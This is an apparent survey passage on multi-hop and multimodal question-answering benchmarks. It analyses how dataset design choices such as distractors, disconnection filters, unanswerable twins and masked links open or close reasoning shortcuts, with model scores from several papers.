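Another way to test models on images is to take a table they can already read and replace some of the names with pictures. Mathur, Bafna and colleagues (2024) did this in *Knowledge-Aware Reasoning over Multimodal Semi-structured Tables*, using four existing sets of questions about Wikipedia tables, including HybridQA. A table might show a team's logo or a politician's face instead of the name. Their dataset, MMTabQA, has 69,740 questions about 25,026 tables.

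This design allows a comparison of one model's answers to the same question with the pictures, with blank placeholders in their place, and with the original names restored. The table gives GPT-4o's scores on the questions from WikiTableQuestions, one of the four sets. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer.

| What the picture replaces | Placeholders | Pictures | Original names |
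|---|---|---|---|
| A name in the question | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87.8% |
| A name in the answer | 38.0% | 49.3% | 84.9% |
| A name needed only along the way | 70.8% | 69.6% | 84.6% |

GPT-4o often did well without the pictures or the names. It may have inferred the missing names from the rest of the row or memorized the Wikipedia table. Some questions may not require the names at all. For instance, counting rows may be enough to answer how many times something happened.

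The pictures helped when the replaced name was in the question or answer. They made no difference when the name was only an intermediate step. Restoring the names raised the score on those questions by about 14 points, so the names mattered for some of them, but GPT-4o failed to get the names from the pictures.

On the corresponding questions from another set, WikiSQL, adding pictures lowered the score from 72.4% to 57.8%. Part of this drop may come from refusals rather than poor vision. Mathur and colleagues report that GPT-4o refused some questions with pictures on policy grounds, and many of the pictures show people.

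MMTabQA also has questions about appearance, in which Google's Gemini replaced a name with a description of the picture. Reviewers rejected 15.6% of a sample of 500 for reasons such as the description being wrong or fitting several pictures. GPT-4o still correctly answered 42.4% of the appearance questions based on WikiTableQuestions without seeing any pictures, and 47.6% with them. When it saw the whole table as one image, it reached 51.8%.

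The test is an imperfect measure of how well a model links sources. Some questions require the model to recognise a politician in a photograph, and it may fail them because it can't identify the face and the table doesn't help. It can also answer correctly because it has memorised the table.

### Gold images and found images

*CrossModalQA* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent comparison. It the links 4,987 Wikipedia articles and 4,431 Wikimedia Commons images in a graph, and uses a language model to write 1,863 questions from connected parts of it. The questions average 3.5 hops, but this figure is not comparable with HotpotQA's because *CrossModalQA* counts going from a picture to the name of what it shows as a hop.

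The questions follow five patterns. In some, a system has to recognise something from a description of its appearance and then look up a fact about it. Others start with facts and lead to a picture. Cai and colleagues gave GPT-4o the gold texts, the gold images, both or neither. The table gives its exact-match scores.

| Pattern | Neither | Texts | Images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, then text | 20.2% | 75.7% | 30.9% | 77.3% |
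| Text, then image | 29.8% | 31.1% | 66.6% | 64.2% |
| Image, then text, then image | 37.2% | 39.4% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Several images with a shared answer | 21.7% | 81.1% | 43.5% | 82.9% |
| Comparing a set of images | 8.3% | 17.0% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| All questions | 24.3% | 49.8% | 50.2% | 66.1% |

Cai and colleagues conclude from the last row that the questions require both texts and images. The results for the separate patterns suggest a different explanation. Texts alone worked about as well as both sources together, or better, for the first and fourth patterns, and images alone did for the other three. The overall score rose from 50% to 66% largely because some questions needed texts and others needed images, not because individual questions needed both.

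The researchers acknowledge part of the problem, which they call an "oracle shortcut". If the answer is the colour of a building, a system is meant to work out which building from the text and then find its picture. Supplying the gold picture lets it skip that work. Gold texts create the same problem. If a question describes an animal's appearance and asks where it lives, supplying the right article reveals which animal it is.

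The supplied-context setting, at least without distractors, therefore cannot test whether a system links these sources, even if the questions would be hard in the open setting. MultiModalQA partly avoids this problem by supplying distractors along with the gold evidence.

Cai and colleagues also tested systems that search for their own evidence. All of them used GPT-4o to write the answer, yet none matched the exact-match score that GPT-4o achieved from memory:

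| System | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 24.3% | 27.6 |
| M²RAG, searching texts and images | 14.2% | 27.5 |
| mKG-RAG, searching for images | 19.0% | 20.1 |
| mKG-RAG, searching for text | 19.2% | 22.1 |

M²RAG's first five results included at least one piece of gold evidence for 71% of the questions, but on average only 32% of the gold evidence. Incomplete evidence apparently misled GPT-4o on questions it could have answered without retrieval. But M²RAG's F1 was almost as high as GPT-4o's, so some of its lost exact matches may be due to extra or missing details in otherwise correct answers.

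*MKG-RAG-Bench* (2026) reports a better result for search. In a similar test with a graph of texts and images, search improved answers on most measures. The gains were much smaller for questions involving images than for text-only questions, and answer quality closely followed search quality.

Cai and colleagues likewise argue that better search matters more than a better model. Without search, going from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o added only 4.5 points, while the gold evidence added 41.8. But both models are from 2024, and the gold evidence includes pictures that identify the entity the question is about, which the system was supposed to work out itself. The 41.8 points therefore include the benefit of being given that answer as well as the benefit of finding the evidence. Finding the evidence is also not enough for questions that compare a set of images, since GPT-4o answered only 29.2% of them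 even with all the gold evidence.

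## Dataset choices that close or open shortcuts

The gold pictures in CrossModalQA gave away a step because of how the researchers set up the test. Many shortcuts in text benchmarks also result from design choices, such as who writes the questions and where the distractors come from. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue all draw on Wikipedia but differ in these choices, so comparing them suggests which choices matter.

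### Three ways to write a question

HotpotQA's workers wrote questions freely about two linked paragraphs. The questions are fairly natural, but a worker can easily include a detail that gives the answer away, as in the question about the founder of Kaiser Ventures. Jiang and Bansal point out that the workers also never saw the distractor paragraphs and so could not check whether any of them offered a plausible wrong answer.

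*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) describes 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset whose questions were generated from templates. The dataset combines Wikipedia's text with facts from Wikidata, such as "Louis XIV, father, Louis XIII". Two facts that share an entity can fill a template to produce a question like "What is the date of birth of the father of Louis XIV?" Other questions use one of 28 logical rules that merge two relations into one. For example, the mother of a person's father is that person's paternal grandmother. "Who is the paternal grandmother of Mervyn Tuchet, 4th Earl of Castlehaven?" therefore takes two steps, although it names only one relation.

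Templates leave little room for redundant details, and every question comes with a record of the steps needed to answer it. Even so, a single-hop model could answer 154,878 of the 192,606 questions. The builders put all of these in the training data. The same kind of model scored 55.9 F1 on the dataset, compared with 64.6 on HotpotQA, so the templates reduced the problem only modestly.

In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) joined single-paragraph questions that other researchers had published. MultiModalQA also joins existing questions, but for MuSiQue they first tested whether the second question depends on the answer to the first. In the Lloyd Dane example, one question asks where Dane was born, and the other asks which county Eldon is in. Replacing "Eldon" with a description of Dane's birthplace makes a two-hop question.

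### When skipping steps pays

Trivedi and colleagues give a simple argument for testing the parts. Suppose a model performs each step correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets all *k* steps right with probability

$$p^k$$

The same model might also answer the last step without the earlier answers, for example because only one paragraph mentions a county. This works with probability *r*, which does not depend on *k* because the model skips the earlier steps.

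With *p* = 0.9, a model that follows every step succeeds on 81% of two-hop questions, 73% of three-hop questions and 66% of four-hop questions. If *r* = 0.7, skipping to the last step works less often than following the chain for two or three hops, but more often for four. Adding hops can therefore favor the shortcut. A dataset builder who wants to reward following the full chain has to keep *r* below *p<sup>k</sup>*, which in practice means making the last step hard to answer alone.

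Their example of a high *r* comes from HotpotQA. The question asks which satirical novel the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known for. A reader should first identify the author as Kurt Vonnegut, but can skip this step because the paragraphs mention only one person who is best known for a satirical novel. The revised version asks about a novel, and its paragraphs mention three such authors, so a reader has to know which one the question means.

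### MuSiQue's condition

The builders turned this into a rule that a program can check. Let *q<sub>i</sub>* be one of the sub-questions, *a<sub>i</sub>* its answer and *C* the supplied paragraphs. Let *E* be the set of pairs in which *q<sub>i</sub>* needs the answer to an earlier sub-question *q<sub>j</sub>*. A question passes if a strong trained model *M* fails in both of these ways:

$$\forall (q_j, q_i) \in E:\; M(q_i^{\,m_j};\, C) \neq a_i$$

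$$\forall q_i:\; M(q_i;\, \varnothing) \neq a_i$$

In the first line, *q<sub>i</sub><sup>m<sub>j</sub></sup>* is the sub-question with the earlier answer hidden. For the Lloyd Dane question, it would read roughly "Which county is [hidden] in?" If the model still answers "Miller County", it can find the answer in the paragraphs without the earlier answer. The second line tests whether the model can answer a sub-question without any paragraphs, which would mean it is guessing or remembering.

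The builders apply the condition while constructing the dataset, so they can discard any question that fails it. Trivedi and colleagues' earlier probe instead measures disconnected reasoning on a finished dataset.

### From single questions to MuSiQue

The builders followed eight steps:

1. They collected questions from five datasets based on Wikipedia, including SQuAD and Natural Questions. They dropped any question that none of five trained models could answer even partly, because such questions often contain errors.
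2. They paired two questions if the answer to the first was a named entity that the second mentioned. Three automatic checks tested whether both questions meant the same entity.
3. They tested each pair against the condition. A model saw the first question without its paragraph, and the second question with the linking entity hidden and nine distractors added. They kept a pair only if the model did badly enough on both.
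4. They chained the remaining pairs into questions with two to four hops. The chains have six shapes, and in some of them one step needs the answers to two earlier steps.
5. They split the questions so that no single-paragraph question, answer or gold paragraph in the training data also appeared in the development or test data.
6. They gave each question 20 paragraphs. The distractors came from paragraphs that answer other questions in the collection, instead of from Wikipedia as a whole.
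7. Seventeen crowd workers turned each chain into a readable question. They rejected about 8% of the links because the two mentions did not refer to the same thing.
8. For every question, they made an unanswerable twin by choosing one step and leaving out every paragraph that contained its answer.

The resulting dataset has 24,814 answerable questions and as many twins. Step 3, the disconnection filter, removed the most material. It kept 74.5% of the candidate first questions but only 26.5% of the candidate second questions, because the model could answer almost three quarters of the second questions reasonably well without knowing what they were about.

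Some of the finished questions do not meet the condition. When the builders repeated the test on the development questions with models trained on the final data, 21% of the second questions failed. They had also simplified the test by removing the paragraphs only for first questions, so they would not have dropped the Lloyd Dane question even if a model could name Eldon's county without a paragraph.

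### How the three datasets compare

Trivedi and colleagues trained models on about 20,000 questions from each dataset. Some of the models could not link paragraphs, and others were not given the question or the paragraphs. The table gives F1 scores for the answers.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Best model with everything | 74.9 | 79.8 | 49.8 |
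| One paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Paragraphs without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Question without the paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |

The one-paragraph model scored about half as high on MuSiQue as on the other two datasets. The most surprising score is the 50.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which came from a model that was not given the question. That model also identified the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 92.0, so the dataset evidently has patterns that reveal both the evidence and the likely answer.

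Position may be one of these patterns, since the supporting sentences come at the start of a paragraph more often than in HotpotQA. When Ho and colleagues disturbed this pattern, performance fell by about 13%, but by 8.9% when the model had also learned to identify the supporting sentences and relations.

MuSiQue looks less resistant to shortcuts when the disconnected-reasoning score is measured as a share of the model's total score. The MuSiQue paper applied the disconnected-reasoning probe to the same kind of model on all three datasets. Disconnected reasoning could account for 68.8 of that model's 74.9 points on HotpotQA (92%), 63.4 of 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA (80%) and 37.8 of 47.3 on MuSiQue (80%). MuSiQue greatly lowered the score a model could get through disconnected reasoning, but it also lowered the score of a model that could read everything.

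The results by number of hops are more encouraging. One system, which splits the question into steps and answers them in order, scored 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop questions and 28.1 on four-hop questions. These scores are fairly close to the 58, 44 and 33 that the formula gives if each step succeeds 76% of the time. A second model, which answered in one go, scored about 42 for every number of hops, as we would expect from a model that skips to the last step, although other causes are possible.

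### Removing one precaution at a time

To find out which parts of the process mattered, the builders made new versions of the dataset with one choice changed.

| Version of MuSiQue | One paragraph | All paragraphs | No question |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 32.0 | 42.3 | 3.4 |
| No disconnection filter | 59.2 | 60.6 | 8.6 |
| Random split into training and test data | 85.1 | 87.3 | 69.5 |
| Distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 50.3 | 12.4 |
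| 10 paragraphs instead of 20 | 28.0 | 54.1 | 5.5 |

Without the filter, the one-paragraph model did almost as well as one that read all the paragraphs. Joining questions is therefore not enough by itself, since most of the benefit comes from testing the parts first. (In the version without the filter, a language model wrote the final questions instead of people, so the comparison is not exact.)

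The random split had an even larger effect. MuSiQue can use the same single-paragraph question in up to 100 chains, so a random split puts many of the same facts in the training and test data, which lets a model memorize them during training. With this split, a model scored 69.5 even without seeing the question, probably because it had learned to associate the paragraphs with answers. This risk is greatest for datasets that reuse their parts. The result is less relevant to HotpotQA, whose workers wrote each question separately.

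A model can also learn what gold paragraphs tend to look like if they come from a selected pool and the distractors come from all of Wikipedia. Without the question, the model identified MuSiQue's gold paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4 when the distractors came from anywhere in Wikipedia, and an F1 of zero when they came from the same pool as the gold paragraphs.

Adding more distractors did not work as well. Going from 10 to 20 paragraphs lowered the score of the model that reads everything from 54.1 to 42.3, but the one-paragraph model's score rose from 28.0 to 32.0, so the gap shrank from 26 points to 10. The larger set was harder mostly for the model that could link its sources.

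### Unanswerable twins

The twins are meant to detect models that get the right answer without checking the whole chain. Without the paragraphs that mention Eldon, a careful reader can no longer answer the Lloyd Dane question, but a system that looks for the only county in the remaining paragraphs may still answer.

As in the earlier sufficiency test, a model that misjudges either version gets zero for the pair. Under this rule, the one-paragraph model fell from 35.7 to 2.3 on the test questions, while the best model that read everything fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

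Shortcuts may explain more of a stronger model's score than the 2.3 suggests. The measure is much stricter, and a model that reads one paragraph has almost no way to tell whether another is missing. A stronger model can do much better without linking information across paragraphs, as the sufficiency test on HotpotQA showed. Still, the twins remove most of the reward for ignoring part of the evidence, and a person who checked 50 examples agreed with the label in 45 of them.

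Many later studies omit this safeguard. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, tests models only on the 2,417 answerable development questions. Zhang and colleagues let models declare a question unanswerable, but also told them in the prompt that the documents cover the answer.

### Harder distractors for HotpotQA

Repairing an existing dataset would take less work than building a new one. Min and colleagues tried this by giving HotpotQA's questions harder distractors. For each question, they retrieved 50 paragraphs with a word-matching search, then used the eight that their one-paragraph model scored as most likely to contain the answer. Only about 10% of the new distractors matched the old ones.

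| Distractors in the test | Trained on the original distractors | Trained on harder distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Harder | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Harder and of the same type as the gold paragraphs | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The new distractors lowered the model's score by 20 points, but retraining recovered about two thirds of the loss, bringing the score to 60.10. This model can't link paragraphs however it is trained, so that score comes entirely from answers that need no linking. The recovery is clearer evidence of remaining shortcuts than the similar one in Jiang and Bansal's experiment, where the model read all the paragraphs and might have learned to connect them.

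The third row makes the result more convincing. The researchers kept only paragraphs about the same type of thing as the gold paragraphs, such as a person, which should weaken the answer-type cue. The retrained model still scored 58.42.

There are two likely reasons. About a third of the bridge questions need only one step, whatever the distractors are. For the others, the search can miss paragraphs that would make good distractors. A search for the words in the bonobo question returns nature reserves, so even the best eight of 50 results may not include another animal with a former name. The researchers concluded that finding a small set of distractors that forces a model to link its sources was still an open problem.

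### Adding a step at the end

*MoreHopQA* (Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original paragraphs but changes the questions. A model can copy almost every answer in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue straight from the text, so *MoreHopQA* takes two-hop questions from all three and adds an operation whose result does not appear in the paragraphs. One question originally asked when Louis XIV's father was born. The extended version asks for the date three weeks later, so the answer changes from 27 September to 18 October 1601.

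They wrote 97 templates for such operations, which involve arithmetic, common sense or handling letters. A program applied the templates to 462 questions, and people checked a sample of the results. The final set has 1,118 questions, each with its two gold paragraphs and no distractors.

GPT-4's exact-match score fell from 88.7% on the original questions to 73.3% on the extended ones, and Llama-3-70B's fell from 88.3% to 59.2%. People averaged 84.3% on these. GPT-4 answered only 150 of the extended questions because of the cost.

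The drop is real, but it says little about linking. Schnitzler and colleagues also tested the added operation alone, which GPT-4 performed correctly 82.0% of the time and Llama-3-70B 66.7%. If a model answers the two-hop question as well as before and then performs the operation as well as it does alone, the expected scores are

$$0.887 \times 0.820 \approx 0.727 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.883 \times 0.667 \approx 0.589$$

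The models got almost exactly these scores. The added step makes the final answer harder to guess, since a model can no longer copy it. But a model that finds the father's date of birth by a shortcut can add three weeks to it as easily as one that worked out who the father was.

Schnitzler and colleagues also looked for shortcuts in the original part of each question. GPT-4 answered all the sub-questions and their combinations correctly for 38.7% of the questions, which they call "perfect reasoning". For another 28.7%, it answered the two-hop question correctly but got one of its two parts wrong, which they count as shortcut reasoning. The shortcut figure is probably too high because they required an exact match. On the first sub-question, GPT-4 scored 72.7% on exact match but 84.0 on F1, so some of the failures must be partly correct answers or differences in wording.

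*Omanic* extends MuSiQue's two-hop questions to four hops in a similar way, with a calculation inside the chain. The *p<sup>k</sup>* argument gives a rough check here. Reasoning step by step, GPT-5.4 answered the four sub-questions correctly 93.8%, 95.7%, 92.7% and 79.6% of the time when it had the right earlier answers. Multiplying these gives 66%, but the model chose the right option for 70.8% of the full questions. Two other models also scored above the product, by 6 or 7 points. The models may have guessed some answers from the four options, or their mistakes may cluster in the same questions, which would make the product too low.

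### What the precautions cost

Whether a question meets MuSiQue's condition depends on the model used to test it. MuSiQue used Longformer, which is small by current standards and stores far fewer facts than a large language model. A question that Longformer could not answer without paragraphs in 2021 may be easy for a model that has memorized much of Wikipedia. To check that the dataset was not hard for only one type of model, MuSiQue also tested an older design without the transformer architecture, which scored only 13.6 F1.

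Newer filters have a different weakness because they discard questions that a model solved properly along with those that it guessed. *Omanic*, for example, makes its training set harder by dropping questions that at least two of four small models can answer. MuSiQue's test removes a question only if a model can still answer part of it when an entity needed for that part is hidden.

Joined questions can also sound strange. MuSiQue includes "Who is the spouse of a cast member of Secrets of a Windmill Girl?" MoreHopQA's templates produce even stranger ones. One question asks for the last letter of the first name of Mervyn Tuchet's paternal grandmother joined to the first letter of her last name, in lowercase, and the answer is "ym". Few people would ever ask this, so a model that scores well on such questions may not do as well on the questions people do ask.

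People did worse on MuSiQue too. The same crowd workers answered 125 questions from each dataset, scoring an F1 of 78.0 on MuSiQue, compared with 84.5 on HotpotQA and 83.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. They identified the gold paragraphs about as well on MuSiQue as on HotpotQA (93.9 against 92.5), so they seem to have had more trouble answering the questions than finding the evidence.

Some of MuSiQue's questions are faulty. Schnitzler and colleagues give three examples:

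- The intended answer to the *Windmill Girl* question is John Alderton, the husband of Pauline Collins. The gold paragraph only lists the two as actors in the same film.
- Another question asks for the spouse of the author of *Queen of the Elephants*, Mark Shand. The paragraph about his wife, Clio Goldsmith, does not mention him.
- A third asks who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. That company, Orion Pictures, had five founders, but the reference answer names only Mike Medavoy.

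In the first two cases, a model can't complete the chain from the text. It has to recall the marriage or guess from the type of answer. The faulty evidence therefore opens the shortcuts that the filter was meant to close.

Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, estimated how common such gaps are. GPT-4.1-mini searched for evidence one step at a time and was prompted separately to judge whether the retrieved text could answer each of MuSiQue's sub-questions. Even when the search had found the gold paragraph for a step, the model judged the text insufficient 18.3% of the time. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because in a check against human judgments the model wrongly said "no" more often than it wrongly said "yes". But the researchers also searched the rest of the collection and found no passage stating the missing fact in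 97.7% of their failures. Many of these steps therefore could not have been solved by reasoning over the documents alone.

Distractors, the irrelevant paragraphs supplied with a question, add another kind of difficulty. *To Isolate or to Score?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 100 MuSiQue questions with 20 paragraphs each. The model reached 21.3 F1 when it read all the paragraphs at once and 39.6 with a method that scores them first. The questions and model were the same, so nearly half of the higher F1 depended on how the system handled irrelevant text.

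### How current models score on MuSiQue

Recent scores are hard to compare because researchers use different subsets, scoring rules and sources of evidence.

| Model | Evidence | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in 2022 | 20 paragraphs | All test questions | 52.3 F1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 paragraphs | 100 questions | 21.3 to 39.6 F1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Search | All development questions | 51.9% to 60.9% |
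| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Apparently none | Four-hop questions | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Apparently none | Four-hop questions | 49.1% |

The percentages are the share of answers that language models judged correct, a more lenient measure than exact match. In the earlier test by Liu, Fu and Wu, which supplied both the paragraphs and the sub-questions, GPT-5 scored 46.8 F1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 69.7. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

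A dataset's difficulty depends on the setting as well as the questions. Mo and colleagues raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from about 52% to 60.9% by having a second program choose the best three of 20 search results at each step. With ordinary search, the same model scored 78.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 48.1% on HotpotQA's bridge questions. MuSiQue was by far the hardest of the three datasets in 2022 when the paragraphs were supplied, but it was not the hardest in this search test.

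Tran and Kiela (2026) report the Gemini scores in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They gave the models each question with an instruction to think step by step, apparently without any documents. If so, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered almost half of MuSiQue's longest questions from memory. The best system in the 2022 comparison scored 28.1 F1 on such questions when given the gold paragraphs. The scoring differs, but a model that can do this must be able to recall many of the individual facts, which breaks the second half of MuSiQue's condition. It may still combine those facts correctly, so the score is evidence of some reasoning, though not of linking sources.

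Researchers now also use MuSiQue's recorded steps as training material. *Compositional Self-Improvement* takes questions from the training set and has a model answer their sub-questions in order, inserting each answer into the next sub-question. The researchers left out 22 training questions because they matched a development question or sub-question, so the two sets overlapped slightly despite MuSiQue's careful split. A model trained this way may learn to follow chains in general, but it also gets used to MuSiQue's six chain shapes and question style, and a higher score on the development set could come from either.

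## When the question tells a search agent which path to follow

MuSiQue's questions state the steps needed to answer them. A system given "Which county does Lloyd Dane's birthplace belong to?" can tell before it reads anything that it needs to find a birthplace and then a county. This particularly helps a *search agent*, a language model that runs many searches and chooses each one itself, because it has less to work out about what to look for.

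Because a search agent decides what to search for, which pages to open and when to stop, researchers have to limit how many searches it can make and how much text it can read. They can also log every page it opens and compare its path with the intended one. Two agents with the same score may fail for different reasons. For example, one may stop searching too early, while the other opens the right pages but draws the wrong conclusion.

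### Three questions about Kane Cornes

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Deep Search* that most benchmarks for search agents contain hints that make the task easier. They introduce WebDetective, a benchmark without such hints, and explain the difference with three questions. The answer to all three is Graham Cornes, the father of the Australian footballer Kane Cornes.

| What the question does | Example | Benchmark in this style |
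|---|---|---|
| Narrates the path | Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes? | HotpotQA |
| Lists attributes | Which former footballer presents on radio station 5AA and is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007? | BrowseComp |
| Gives no hints | Who is the father of Kane Cornes? | WebDetective |

When the question spells out the path, an agent can turn it into searches one phrase at a time. It finds that Kane's brother is Chad, Chad's stepmother is Nicole, and Nicole's husband is Graham. The agent still has to link its sources, because it needs each name to find the next, but it doesn't have to work out that Kane's brother is a useful place to start.

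The attribute question gives the agent no name to start from. The agent could look for presenters on 5AA, or for Labor candidates in 2007, and check each person against the other conditions. Song and colleagues call this filtering rather than exploration. That seems a little harsh, since the agent has to decide which condition to search for first, and checking one person may take several pages. Such questions were also hard for the agents that Chen and colleagues tested on BrowseComp-Plus. However, one distinctive attribute may identify the person, and the agent can then ignore the rest.

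The hint-free question is the easiest of the three on ordinary Wikipedia because Kane's page links to his father's. WebDetective therefore uses an altered copy.

### How WebDetective hides the direct route

The builders made each question as follows:

1. They took a simple question about one Wikipedia page whose answer is the subject of another page, such as Kane's father.
2. They removed the direct link between the two pages. A program then looked for the shortest other route by checking all pages one link away, then all pages two links away, and so on. For Kane, the route runs through Chad and Nicole to Graham.
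3. For each link on the route, the program saved the sentence that contains it as gold evidence.
4. A language model, Qwen3-235B, checked that the question needs all of this evidence.
5. Two researchers reviewed the questions that passed.
6. The builders masked the names along the route. An agent can see Chad's name only on Kane's page, Nicole's only on Chad's page, and Graham's only on Nicole's page.

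With *q* for the question, *a* for the answer, *E* for all the evidence and *e<sub>i</sub>* for one piece of it, the model *M* in step 4 has to meet three conditions:

$$M(q) \neq a, \qquad M(q, E) = a, \qquad M(q, E \setminus \{e_i\}) \neq a \;\text{ for every } i$$

It must fail without evidence, succeed with all of it, and fail if any piece is missing. The last condition removes questions with redundant evidence, like the one about the founder of Kaiser Ventures.

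The filter is limited by the model it uses, Qwen3-235B. A model that has memorized more might fill in a missing piece or give the answer outright. The filter also let through many faulty questions. The two researchers reviewed about 450 that had passed and kept only 200. They rejected the others for reasons such as gaps in the logic, evidence that did not address the question, and wording that hinted at the route.

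Of the 200 questions, 55% have two hops, 31% have three and 14% have four or more. Some require an inference as well as lookups. For example, no page on the intended route says that Graham is Kane's father, so the agent has to infer it from Graham's marriage to the stepmother of Kane's brother, Chad. The inference is probably right but not certain, since Chad could have been a half-brother with a different father.

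### Having the evidence and using it

Song and colleagues tested 25 models, allowing each up to 40 tool calls per question and 32,000 tokens of text. They checked the answers and also measured whether a model had *sufficient knowledge*, meaning every fact on the route. A fact counted if the model had opened the page containing it or, failing that, could correctly complete a sentence such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___".

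GPT-5 had sufficient knowledge for 79% of the questions but answered 50.5% correctly. Song and colleagues conclude from such gaps that models struggle more with combining evidence than with finding it.

The two percentages don't show how often GPT-5 succeeded when it had sufficient knowledge, because some of its correct answers came from other questions. The paper's score for using knowledge makes it possible to work this out. It is an F1 score, which simplifies to

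$$U = \frac{2c}{s + t}$$

where *s* is the number of questions with sufficient knowledge, *t* is the number the model tried to answer, and *c* is the number it answered correctly with sufficient knowledge. A similar score for refusals helps to determine *t*. For GPT-5, *s* is 158 and *U* is 49.58%. The published scores fit if it declined three questions and *c* is 88, since 2 × 88/(158 + 197) is 49.58%. The same calculation for other models gives these counts of correct answers:

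| Model | All questions | With sufficient knowledge | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 112 of 200 (56%) | 83 of 142 (58%) | 29 of 58 (50%) |
| GPT-5 | 101 of 200 (50.5%) | 88 of 158 (56%) | 13 of 42 (31%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89 of 200 (44.5%) | 75 of 148 (51%) | 14 of 52 (27%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48 of 200 (24%) | 11 of 32 (34%) | 37 of 168 (22%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 43 of 200 (21.5%) | 41 of 145 (28%) | 2 of 55 (4%) |
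| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 of 200 (20%) | 22 of 123 (18%) | 18 of 77 (23%) |

The counts partly support the conclusion. Even with sufficient knowledge, GPT-5 missed 70 of 158 questions, and Qwen3-235B missed more than two thirds. But o3-Pro leads GPT-5 only because of its results on questions for which it supposedly lacked some of the facts. The two models' overall scores are also too close to rank them with confidence, since with 200 questions the margin of error for a score near 50% is about 7 points either way.

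"Sufficient knowledge" also covers less than the name suggests. The sentence about Kane's brother identifies the relevant relative, which is the same hint the builders removed from the question. A model may be able to name Kane's brother and still never retrieve that fact when asked about Kane's father. It then fails to find the path, and the score does not distinguish this from a failure to combine facts it has in front of it.

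Another of the paper's tests supports the same conclusion. It gave each model only the gold evidence the model had already found, without the irrelevant pages and failed searches. GPT-5 then answered 52 of the 70 questions correctly. (The paper defines this rate as a share of the failures, but its figures only add up as shares of all questions with sufficient knowledge.) So GPT-5 could usually combine the relevant facts once someone had picked them out. For the average model, though, the clean evidence fixed fewer failures than it left.

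Song and colleagues also built EvidenceLoop, a program that runs several searches in parallel, stores what they find, and checks each claim in a proposed answer against its source. With DeepSeek-R1, it raised accuracy from 20% to 25%, while the share of questions with sufficient knowledge stayed at 61.5%. The model seems to have used the same knowledge better, although five points is a small difference on 200 questions. With a later version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 28.5%, but the share of questions with sufficient knowledge also rose, from 61% to 68%.

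### More right answers than evidence

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B answered 24% of the questions correctly but had sufficient knowledge for only 16%. If the measure of knowledge captured everything a model needs, the model could have answered the additional questions only by guessing. By the counts above, 37 of its 48 correct answers were to questions for which it lacked at least one of the facts.

Pure luck probably doesn't explain so many correct answers, because the questions aren't multiple choice. A model might make an educated guess, such as naming a famous person with the same surname, or remember the answer directly. Someone who knows that Graham Cornes is Kane's father, but not whom Graham married, would answer correctly and still fail the test of sufficient knowledge. The filter removed only the questions that Qwen3-235B could answer from memory, and Qwen3-235B got just two answers right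 without sufficient knowledge.

The paper's *search score* gives partial credit for combining search with memory. It adds to the sufficient knowledge score any question that a model answered correctly without sufficient knowledge, provided that the model searched and took no more steps than the intended route. GPT-OSS-120B's search score is 23.5%, which is 7.5 points, or 15 questions, above its sufficient knowledge score. For the other 22 questions it answered correctly without sufficient knowledge, it either did not search or took a longer route.

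Some of those longer routes may have been good. One question is which compilation album includes the song "Loneliness of a Middle Distance Runner". The intended route goes through the single on which the song first appeared, but an agent could look through the band's discography instead. Song and colleagues write that they count such a route if a language model can answer the question from the pages the agent opened. But their formula for sufficient knowledge includes only the intended route. If the published figures follow the formula, they understate what the models had found.

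The example also raises a doubt about the masks, because the agent could not read the album's name in the discography if it were visible only on the single's page. Either the masks have gaps or the route through the discography is hypothetical.

The search score should never be lower than sufficient knowledge, since it only adds questions, but it is lower for Qwen3-235B (72.0% against 72.5%) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (56.5% against 61.5%). These other, smaller inconsistencies make the results for GPT-OSS-120B better evidence of a flawed measure than of a model that guesses well. A low figure for sufficient knowledge does not limit the score.

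### Longer chains in AgenticRAGTracer

AgenticRAGTracer, the benchmark for which You and colleagues audited older datasets, still uses questions that spell out the path to follow, but makes the path longer. GPT-4o-mini wrote simple questions about random Wikipedia pages and joined them into comparisons or chains. It then tested each combined question much as Qwen3-235B did for WebDetective. A question passed only if the model failed without documents, failed when any one document was missing, and succeeded with all of them. Three people reviewed every question, leaving 1,305.

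One chain starts from a church in Amherst, Victoria, and has four steps:

1. By 1857, the town had a Wesleyan church.
2. Wesleyanism is associated with Arminianism.
3. Arminianism is based on the ideas of the Dutch Reformed theologian Jacobus Arminius.
4. Arminius gave sermons on the Epistle to the Romans in Amsterdam.

The final question is where the theologian gave these sermons, and it describes him through the church in Amherst, so an agent can read the order of the steps from the wording. The question also describes him as a Dutch Reformed theologian, so an agent could skip the church and search for a Dutch Reformed theologian with sermons on Romans.

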